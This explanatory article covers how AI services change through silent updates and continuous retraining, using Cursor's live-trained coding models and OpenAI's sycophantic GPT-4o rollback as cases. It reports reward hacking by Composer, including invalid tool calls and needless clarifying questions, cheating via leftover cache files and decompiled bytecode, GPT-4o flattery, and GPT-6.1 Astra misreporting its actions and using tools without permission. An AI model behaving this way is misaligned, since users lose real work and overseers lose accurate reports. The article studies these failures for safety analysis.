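# Continuous training, silent updates and the blurring of AI model generations

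## What a model version is and why correction relies on versions

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Developers give their models names and numbers, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but many AI services change between named releases, sometimes without an announcement. In a few products, the developer retrains the model on its users' behaviour every few hours. Most people still treat each name as one fixed model, including the researchers who test it, the companies that build on it and the regulators who read its safety documents.

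These changes matter for safety because nobody yet knows how to build a model without faults. Developers release a system, watch what goes wrong, repair it and check the repair. That routine relies on knowing which version did what.

### How a model becomes a service

Training a model produces weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way. Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers may train it further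 on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether computer code runs correctly. They usually alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

Developers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and a released model is one of these checkpoints. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training, so a developer can keep making new checkpoints from the same base model long after releasing the first one.

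Users never interact with a model's weights alone. They also interact with the system layer, which is everything else that shapes behaviour, including standing instructions, filters, memory and the software that routes each request to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products, describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

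Suppose a programmer pastes some code into an assistant and types, "This function gives the wrong date after 29 February. Fix it and make the tests pass." In a typical service, a router first picks the model that will handle her message. Other software adds a system prompt, which is a block of instructions from the developer that she normally does not see, and may also add notes from her earlier conversations. A filter may check all this text for forbidden content. The model's weights then turn the text into probabilities for the next fragment of the reply, a sampling program picks one fragment, and the process repeats. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning first, and a setting controls how long it may be. Another filter may check the result before it reaches her screen. A change at any of these points can change the fix she gets.

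Companies that build their own products on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), where every request includes a model name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model whose name traditionally includes a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent. Other names are aliases, which stay the same while the version behind them can change. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model.

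Nobody can reliably tell a snapshot from an alias by its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, dateless names are fixed snapshots from the Claude 4.6 generation onward, but they look just like the older aliases. OpenAI lists only a dateless name for GPT-6 Astra. Google promises only that Gemini models with "stable" names "usually don't change". The least fixed of these names is deepseek-chat, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the model behind it through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

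### Five ways a service can change

The most visible change is a named release. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announce Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. If the programmer switches to one of these, different weights handle her leap-year bug, and she knows it because she selected a different name. If she stays with the old name, a release changes nothing for her until the developer retires the old model. Retirement can then move users to a newer model without any action on their part. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, conversations begun on it continued automatically with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

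Developers also announce updates under an existing name. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise signs of distress more accurately. On 28 May 2026 it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant to make answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points. The programmer would see the same entry in her menu before and after each update, and a paper that reports a result for "GPT-5 Instant" without a date could be about either version. It is also unclear from the May announcement whether new weights or new instructions changed the style.

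When a developer repoints an alias, even the announcement may carry little information. OpenAI offers API customers a name, chat-latest, for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses for its paying subscribers. Between 5 May and 24 November 2026, the OpenAI changelog has six entries for it, in nearly identical words, and none describes a difference in behaviour. If the programmer's employer has built an internal coding helper on that name, a different model writes the fix on 25 November than on 23 November, even though her request and the employer's software are the same. Developers can reduce the disruption. In January 2026, OpenAI repointed several audio and video names and listed, for each, the older snapshot that customers could request instead. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes what a "latest" name refers to.

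Changes to the system layer leave the weights alone and are harder to notice. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. That same month, it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on reasoning at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, "Extended", which users pick when they want more care. OpenAI restored the Extended level on 4 February, 25 days after the mistake, and covered all of these changes in a release notes entry with that date. For most of that time, a programmer who had chosen Extended for a tricky date calculation would have got less reasoning than she selected, even though she was using the model she selected and its weights had not changed.

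Such changes can also affect one product and not another. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that updates to the instructions in its Claude apps do not apply to the Claude API, so the same model can respond differently in each. Even a fixed snapshot's behaviour can change. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name stay constant, but warns that updates to the router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) or the sampling software occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

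Continuous training is the least visible of the five, at least when the developer attaches no public version number to each result. It means retraining a deployed model at short intervals on data from its own use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions (changes that make it worse at something it did well before) and puts it into service if the results are good. One checkpoint answers the programmer's request, and her reaction, such as keeping the edit or sending an annoyed follow-up, helps train the next. If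 she comes back with a similar bug in the evening, she may be using different weights.

This order of visibility is rough, because visibility depends on what the developer publishes as well as what it changes. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. By this definition, an undisclosed change to a safety classifier is silent even though the model's weights stay the same, while a retrained model with a version number and public documentation is not. Any of the last four kinds of change can be silent.

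### What correction needs from a version

Iterative correction has four steps: deploy a system, observe its faults, fix them, and compare the result with the previous version. To see what each step needs, suppose that on a small share of requests like the programmer's, the assistant makes the tests pass by deleting the one that fails.

Developers commonly run a release gate at deployment, a set of tests that a new version must pass before users receive it. The results describe only that version, so users have to receive the same system that the developer tested. If someone rewrites the system prompt the next day, people are using a system that is similar, but not identical, to the tested one.

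Observing a fault takes time and many users. A single programmer who notices a missing test may blame herself. A pattern appears only when reports about the same version accumulate. If a fault affects one request in ten thousand and the weights change every few days, the developer is counting reports across different versions, some of which may not have the fault.

To fix the fault, engineers first have to reproduce it by sending the same request to the same version with the same settings. Then they have to find the cause. Post-training may have rewarded passing tests, and the model may have learned to delete them. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Alternatively, a new line in the system prompt may tell the assistant to finish quickly, or a shorter reasoning time may leave it too little room to find the real bug.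 The first cause requires retraining, while the others require editing the prompt or changing a setting. Engineers can tell these causes apart by varying one thing at a time, but only if they can keep everything else fixed.

Engineers test a repair by running the old and new versions on the same requests, to see whether the deletions have stopped and whether anything else has got worse. Without a working old version, they can still measure how the new one behaves, but they cannot separate the effect of their repair from drift, the general change in a system's behaviour over time. They also need the old version for a rollback, which returns users to it. A rollback is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier weights and the settings that went with them.

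In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it to improve the length of the model's answers. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI's one-sentence notice doesn't give the size of the increase or the kind of content, so it is weak evidence about the fault itself. It does show how versions help with correction, because OpenAI could connect the increase to a particular snapshot and had an earlier one to go back to.

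Customers are often in a worse position than the developer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Any image score from those three days was now out of date, though the models' names had not changed, and the notice mentions no earlier snapshot that customers could use to measure the difference. Researchers have the same problem with published results. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the faster, non-reasoning GPT-5 model. The user didn't mind the system prompt staying secret as long as it stayed fixed, and wanted only behaviour that "won't change out from under published results".

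So a version can exist only for the developer. Cursor has a distinct checkpoint for every five-hour cycle and, according to Jackson and colleagues, checks each new one for regressions against the last. The company can still carry out all four steps, though it has to do so quickly. An outside researcher who finds Composer deleting tests on Tuesday needs a way to identify that day's checkpoint and run it again.

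### Learning from deployment, or one decisive try

How far to rely on this routine is among the oldest disputes about AI safety. OpenAI relies on it heavily. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around March 2025, the company wrote that it once expected artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, to arrive as a sudden leap. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, a principle it calls iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post inclines the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

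Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of the race to build such systems, think the routine fails when it matters most. In a passage that *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes, they divide AI development into a Before, when a system is too weak to kill people or resist correction, and an After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to get the system to pursue the aims they intend (align it) Before, and that alignment has to carry over to the conditions After, when a failure would leave nobody to repair it. This is often called the "first critical try". Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, roughly the power to overcome it if they tried.

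Both camps usually picture distinct generations, either a current system and a next one or a last safe model and a first dangerous one. The "continuous" progress in OpenAI's post happens in small steps of capability, and people can study the system at each step before the next arrives. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* addresses gradual change and argues that a continuous process can still move too fast for anyone to learn from its early stages, but its examples are space probes and invasions. A service whose weights, instructions and settings change separately, on different days, fits neither picture well. Someone who wants to learn from "the current system" has to specify which one that is, and someone worried about the first critical try has to allow that it might come with an update that nobody thought of as a new model.

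## Systems retrained on their users every few hours

Cursor has given the fullest public account of continuous training. The company first applied it to Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types, and later to Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole coding tasks. All the performance figures below are Cursor's own.

### Learning from the Tab key

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves her cursor. If the model is confident enough about what she will do next, the editor shows its prediction, and she can press the Tab key to accept it or ignore it and keep typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, and "online" means that the training data comes from the model's own current use.)

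Cursor wanted to use this data to reduce bad suggestions, which interrupt people. One option was a separate filter like the one GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had in 2022. That filter scored each suggestion using eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and dropped any that scored below 15%. Cursor decided instead to train Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail.

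It used a policy gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and the reward is a number that scores each action. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

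0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will hold back its weaker suggestions, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it when to do so. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

To turn rewards into new weights, the training software relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem, which in its usual form is

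∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, R for the reward and π for the probability the model gives that action. E is an average over the actions the model takes. For each suggestion, the software works out which small change in the weights would make that suggestion more likely and multiplies the change by the reward, so accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

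The average is correct only if the actions come from the same model that the software is updating, which researchers call on-policy data. Suppose a coding model asks a clarifying question on 10% of vague requests and starts editing on the other 90%, and several updates later it asks on 50%. The old records contain nine edits for every question, so they don't accurately represent how people respond to a model that asks half the time. Engineers could compensate by counting each old question five times (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and each old edit about 0.56 times (0.5 ÷ 0.9), but then a few unusual questions could skew the whole update.

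Cursor's method makes deployment a step within training, rather than something that follows it, because the only way to get fresh data is to give users the new weights. This creates pressure to swap models often, since a developer who swaps less often has to either train more slowly or use staler data. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, which would allow 12 to 16 checkpoints a day if the process never paused. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with most other developers, which train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and give users a new model "every few months".

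The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. The reward was designed to encourage this, but the result is weaker evidence that the accepted code got better.

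Tab was at least a very early case of using online reinforcement learning (RL) to improve a language model in production. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source RL project RLinf, called it the first successful use of online RL to improve any production service. That claim is too broad if it includes recommendation feeds, which companies had retrained on user behaviour for years.

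### One cycle of Composer

Composer is harder to train this way because it may read several files, run commands and rewrite code before the user reacts, and the reaction can take up to an hour. It is also far too large to learn to code from users alone. Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor then continued pre-training the model before applying large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks.

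Jackson and colleagues justify adding the live loop by the gap between simulation and real use. Software can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes her mind and gets annoyed.

A cycle starts when Cursor serves a checkpoint to people who use "Auto", the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Code in the editor records what they do with Composer's work, and data pipelines turn those records into rewards. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a few weeks after the model's release, that Cursor looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. The company has not published the exact formula for the rewards.

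Cursor then tests the updated weights before release, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Once a checkpoint passes, swapping it in is quick. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, but a single training step changes relatively few of them, so Cursor and its infrastructure supplier Fireworks built a system that sends only the differences. In the simulated training runs, the servers paused for about 30 seconds to load each new set of weights, and Cassano said the live loop uses the same technology. Most of the roughly five hours must therefore go to collecting data, training and testing. At full speed, the process would produce nearly five checkpoints a day.

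Live training is also inefficient, which limits how much of Composer's behaviour it can shape. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks called the live stage the "cherry on top". In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt one task 16 or even 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user makes a request once, and her reaction depends on her mood and codebase as well as the quality of the answer. The signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of data, and many of the chips sit idle while the data accumulates. A bad experiment also wastes the user's time. For these reasons, Cassano said the model has to be good before it enters the live loop, which can only improve it from there.

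The release gate has to catch regressions within this schedule, and running it more often will raise more false alarms unless Cursor sets a stricter threshold. The gate also depends on keeping benchmark material out of the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, disclosed that an earlier copy of the company's codebase had accidentally ended up in that model's training data, giving it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the data for future models and began a larger revision of the benchmark. Composer's gate uses the same benchmark, and because Cursor trains on the use of its own editor, it has to keep test material out of an unusually large stream of data.

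Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions over the same period. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. An A/B test is a good design here because comparing the new version with a live baseline rules out changes in the users or their projects as the explanation. But Cursor doesn't report the sample size, the duration, the margin of error or how many five-hour cycles produced the gains.

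The training rewards something close to the first two measures, so their improvement is unsurprising. A model can also raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting fewer difficult ones, and Composer did at one point learn to avoid difficult edits. The published test results don't show how often each version made an edit at all, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

### Two reward hacks and what users noticed

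Cursor's engineers expect more reward hacking in live training than in simulation. A user's reaction passes through a long chain of production software before it becomes the final reward, and the model can learn to exploit a flaw anywhere in that chain.

In the first case, the flaw was in the data collection. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any example in which the call was invalid. Because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures. It has not explained how it found the problem.

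The second case was subtler. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. No individual conversation would have looked like cheating, because users sometimes need exactly such a question. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and without a correction the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Engineers caught the trend by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. The flaw resembles the worked example for Tab, where showing nothing earns a reward of zero. This was intended for Tab, because an autocomplete tool should often stay out of the way, but a coding agent that avoids edits isn't doing its job.

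Cursor argues that live training also makes such tricks "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they will object, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report". The company adds that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

The last step assumes what is in dispute, since reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what people want. Cursor's two cases also give the rest of the argument only partial support. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the pipeline was discarding those examples, so the annoyance could not affect training. In the case of the clarifying questions, live use did produce the evidence, because the editing rate records what happened in real sessions. But that rate was not part of the reward, and an engineer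 had to be watching it to notice the problem. Cursor does not credit user complaints with the discovery in either case.

Developers can also catch models cheating in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a codebase. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out the missing function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring agents, without involving users.

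Live training does, however, usually avoid the flaw that made those two tricks possible. They worked because someone had deleted code to create a puzzle and left traces of the answer behind, whereas a real customer's request doesn't usually come with a hidden solution. Cassano also said that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks that they have learned earn rewards there. Training on real work removes this kind of cheating, but it adds the kind that exploits the data pipeline or the user's reactions.

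How well users can police the second kind depends on what they notice. If the assistant makes the tests pass by deleting the one that fails, a programmer who reads the change carefully will undo it and complain, but one who sees only that the tests now pass will keep the edit, and the training will count it as a success. Feedback on Composer arrives within about an hour, so a fault that surfaces a month later has no obvious way to affect the reward. Researchers have also shown experimentally that training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate the people who give it. Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for failures that users quickly see and dislike, but weak for the rest.

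Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often, but to a finished piece of work, which could help the training loop. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening its cycle for now to make training more stable, and would have to lengthen it again later. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Two companies using "Composer" at the same time might then be using models with different weights.

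### How far the practice has spread

The last clear evidence that Cursor trains Composer this way comes from spring 2026, when Cassano said on the podcast that the company was shipping a new version "every few hours". Cursor's later announcements are about named models. The post on Composer 2.5 covers simulated tasks and new training techniques but doesn't mention the live loop. Neither does *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside summary in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described a slower route, in which user feedback helps the company write better evaluations and harder training tasks.

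Composer 2.5 was still available in July, and Cursor promised more models of its size. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) adds that it still offers models from other companies. Neither report mentions retraining on users.

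The loop may still be running. The technical report on Composer 2 also describes two phases of training and omits the live one, yet Cassano confirmed weeks later that the live loop was running. Cursor may treat it as routine maintenance. As of early December 2026, though, no public source confirms that the weights behind Grok Build's own models still change every few hours.

There is less evidence from companies other than Cursor. *RL in Real Life*, by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, as another early adopter of online RL for code suggestions. Cognition describes a slower process for one of its agents. Its engineers noticed that the agent lacked good tools for finding definitions and references in code, so they built those tools, added them to both the editor and the training setup, and retrained the model. According to Cognition's *An Early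 Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, the company then gave a small group of users early access to that model to tune its behaviour on their feedback. Users influenced the weights in both cases, but through engineers' decisions.

Among developers of the largest general-purpose models, the closest candidate is Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 4.20 entered public beta in February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world use, and Aigazine reports a weekly cycle of deployment, data collection, learning and A/B testing. Both are secondary accounts, and neither establishes that the weekly updates changed the model's weights. Better instructions or new tools could also make a model appear to have learned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not publicly described retraining their main models on live use every few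 hours or days.

Large models still learn from user data more slowly, through releases with their own names and dates. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit trained Grok 4.5 together, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data that included records of how developers work with coding agents.

Named releases have also become very frequent. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only a week after GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A week between versions is no slower than the schedule reported for Grok 4.20. But a researcher who reports a fault in GPT-6 Sol and tests GPT-6.1 Sol for it can identify both versions by name, which she can't do with checkpoints that have no public number.

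Memory features differ from continuous training, though in both cases an assistant seems to learn from its user. If a programmer mentions that she prefers short functions, a typical memory feature saves a note and adds it to the text the model receives in her later conversations. The weights stay the same, nobody else's answers change, and deleting the note undoes the effect. In Cursor's loop, her reaction to a long function contributes slightly to a weight change that affects everyone using that checkpoint, and she can't inspect her contribution or take it back.

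Researchers are working on tools that would blur this distinction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, whether a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. A personal assistant trained this way could store what it learned about its owner in its weights, so each owner would end up with a slightly different model.

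## Developers' reports on faulty weight updates

In April 2025, OpenAI also trained a model on its users' reactions, but in an ordinary ChatGPT update rather than a loop of a few hours like Cursor's. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and then published two explanations. Such reports are valuable because only the developer can see the rewards, training data and internal test results behind a change in weights. But the developer also chooses which faults to write about, and in this case employees later gave reporters a somewhat different account.

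### How OpenAI updated GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year, all under the same name. For each update, engineers tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch. In the release note for the August 2024 update, OpenAI wrote that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the responses differed.

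Each update involved new post-training, including reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

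An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and three separate changes each shift the difference 0.4 points towards the flattering one. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes it more common. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find that the frank answer still scored higher each time, by a smaller margin than before.

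OpenAI said only that the changes "may have" combined in this way, and it did not report retraining the model with each change left out, which would have tested the idea. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), likewise reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A good test of the feedback reward alone could have caught the problem if that reward was the main cause, but only a test of the finished model would have worked if the cause was the combination of changes.

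### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the finished model before release with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to follow overall progress. None of the evaluations used for deployment tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI could have avoided this omission, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

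The A/B test relied on much the same signals that the new reward was built on. A small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. If users rate flattering answers too highly, the training and the test share that error, and a larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

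Only the least formal check picked up a problem. Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what they call a "vibe check", and some of them said this model felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few subjective impressions when its measurements looked good. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

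The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. One member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found the model too inclined to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day, a measure that had become important to the product team.

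Both accounts could be literally true, since a discussion on Slack may not count as an explicit flag in a formal review, but they suggest different causes. OpenAI describes a gap in its tests, which better tests can fix. The employees say people identified the problem and raised it, but were overruled because of a usage metric. In that case, better tests would help only if the company let the results outweigh its engagement figures. The employees' account deserves considerable weight because several of them independently supplied specific details, although some of the people interviewed were anonymous.

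### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The release note mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted on X that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Attentive users could therefore know that something had changed, but had no description of what to look out for.

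In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) quotes an example from Reddit in which a user proposed selling literal excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius", and the user reported that it also recommended investing $30,000.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model's behavior was faulty. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous weights. The rollback took about 24 hours because moving traffic faster could have made the service unstable.

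The repair was fast. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, so evidence accumulated within hours. OpenAI also still had the earlier weights. Willison's later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), compares the company's second explanation to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

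The comparison with an outage fits the recovery less well, because after an outage engineers restore a version that worked. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as having "more balanced responses", but that version, released in late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. There had already been signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

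Comparing each version only with the one before catches a sudden jump, like the one in April, but can miss a fault that grows a little with each update, because every baseline already contains part of it. The version OpenAI restored looked acceptable beside its successor, but might have looked quite different beside a GPT-4o from 2024.

OpenAI didn't make a less validating model the default until August, when it switched to a new named model, GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Those cases can't show the effect of the April update alone, because it was live for only a few days and some of the conversations began before it.

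### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to the judgement of expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The company wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

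OpenAI's release notes allow a partial check on the last promise, which the company kept in two updates. On 12 May 2025, it announced a very small change, an edit to GPT-4o's instructions to make sure that the model used the image generator when asked for a picture. The notes for a voice update on 7 June listed known limitations, including rare unintended sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music.

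OpenAI had already fallen short of its promise by then. When it withdrew the o4-mini snapshot on 6 June, five weeks after making the promise, the release notes had no earlier entry for the snapshot's deployment, so anyone relying on them learned of the update and its withdrawal in the same sentence. The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time in January 2026 did not appear in the notes for 25 days.

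Later entries mostly describe improvements. OpenAI promised a "more measured and grounded" tone for GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, and fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" for GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March. The 16 October entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* describes an updated GPT-6 Pro that responds faster, uses tools better and runs several agents in parallel. None of these entries lists a limitation. OpenAI has therefore announced many small changes but seldom explained their drawbacks. The check is also lenient, because both late disclosures came to light when OpenAI corrected a mistake, and an unannounced update that caused no trouble would not appear in the notes.

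There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was reportedly less lazy than before, but it was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress in spring 2025, but eighteen months later a poor result on deception helped stop the release of a flagship model.

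It is harder to know whether the same standard applies to updates released under an existing name, as the faulty GPT-4o update was. The press covers a cancelled flagship, but nobody outside OpenAI hears about a small update that the company quietly cancels.

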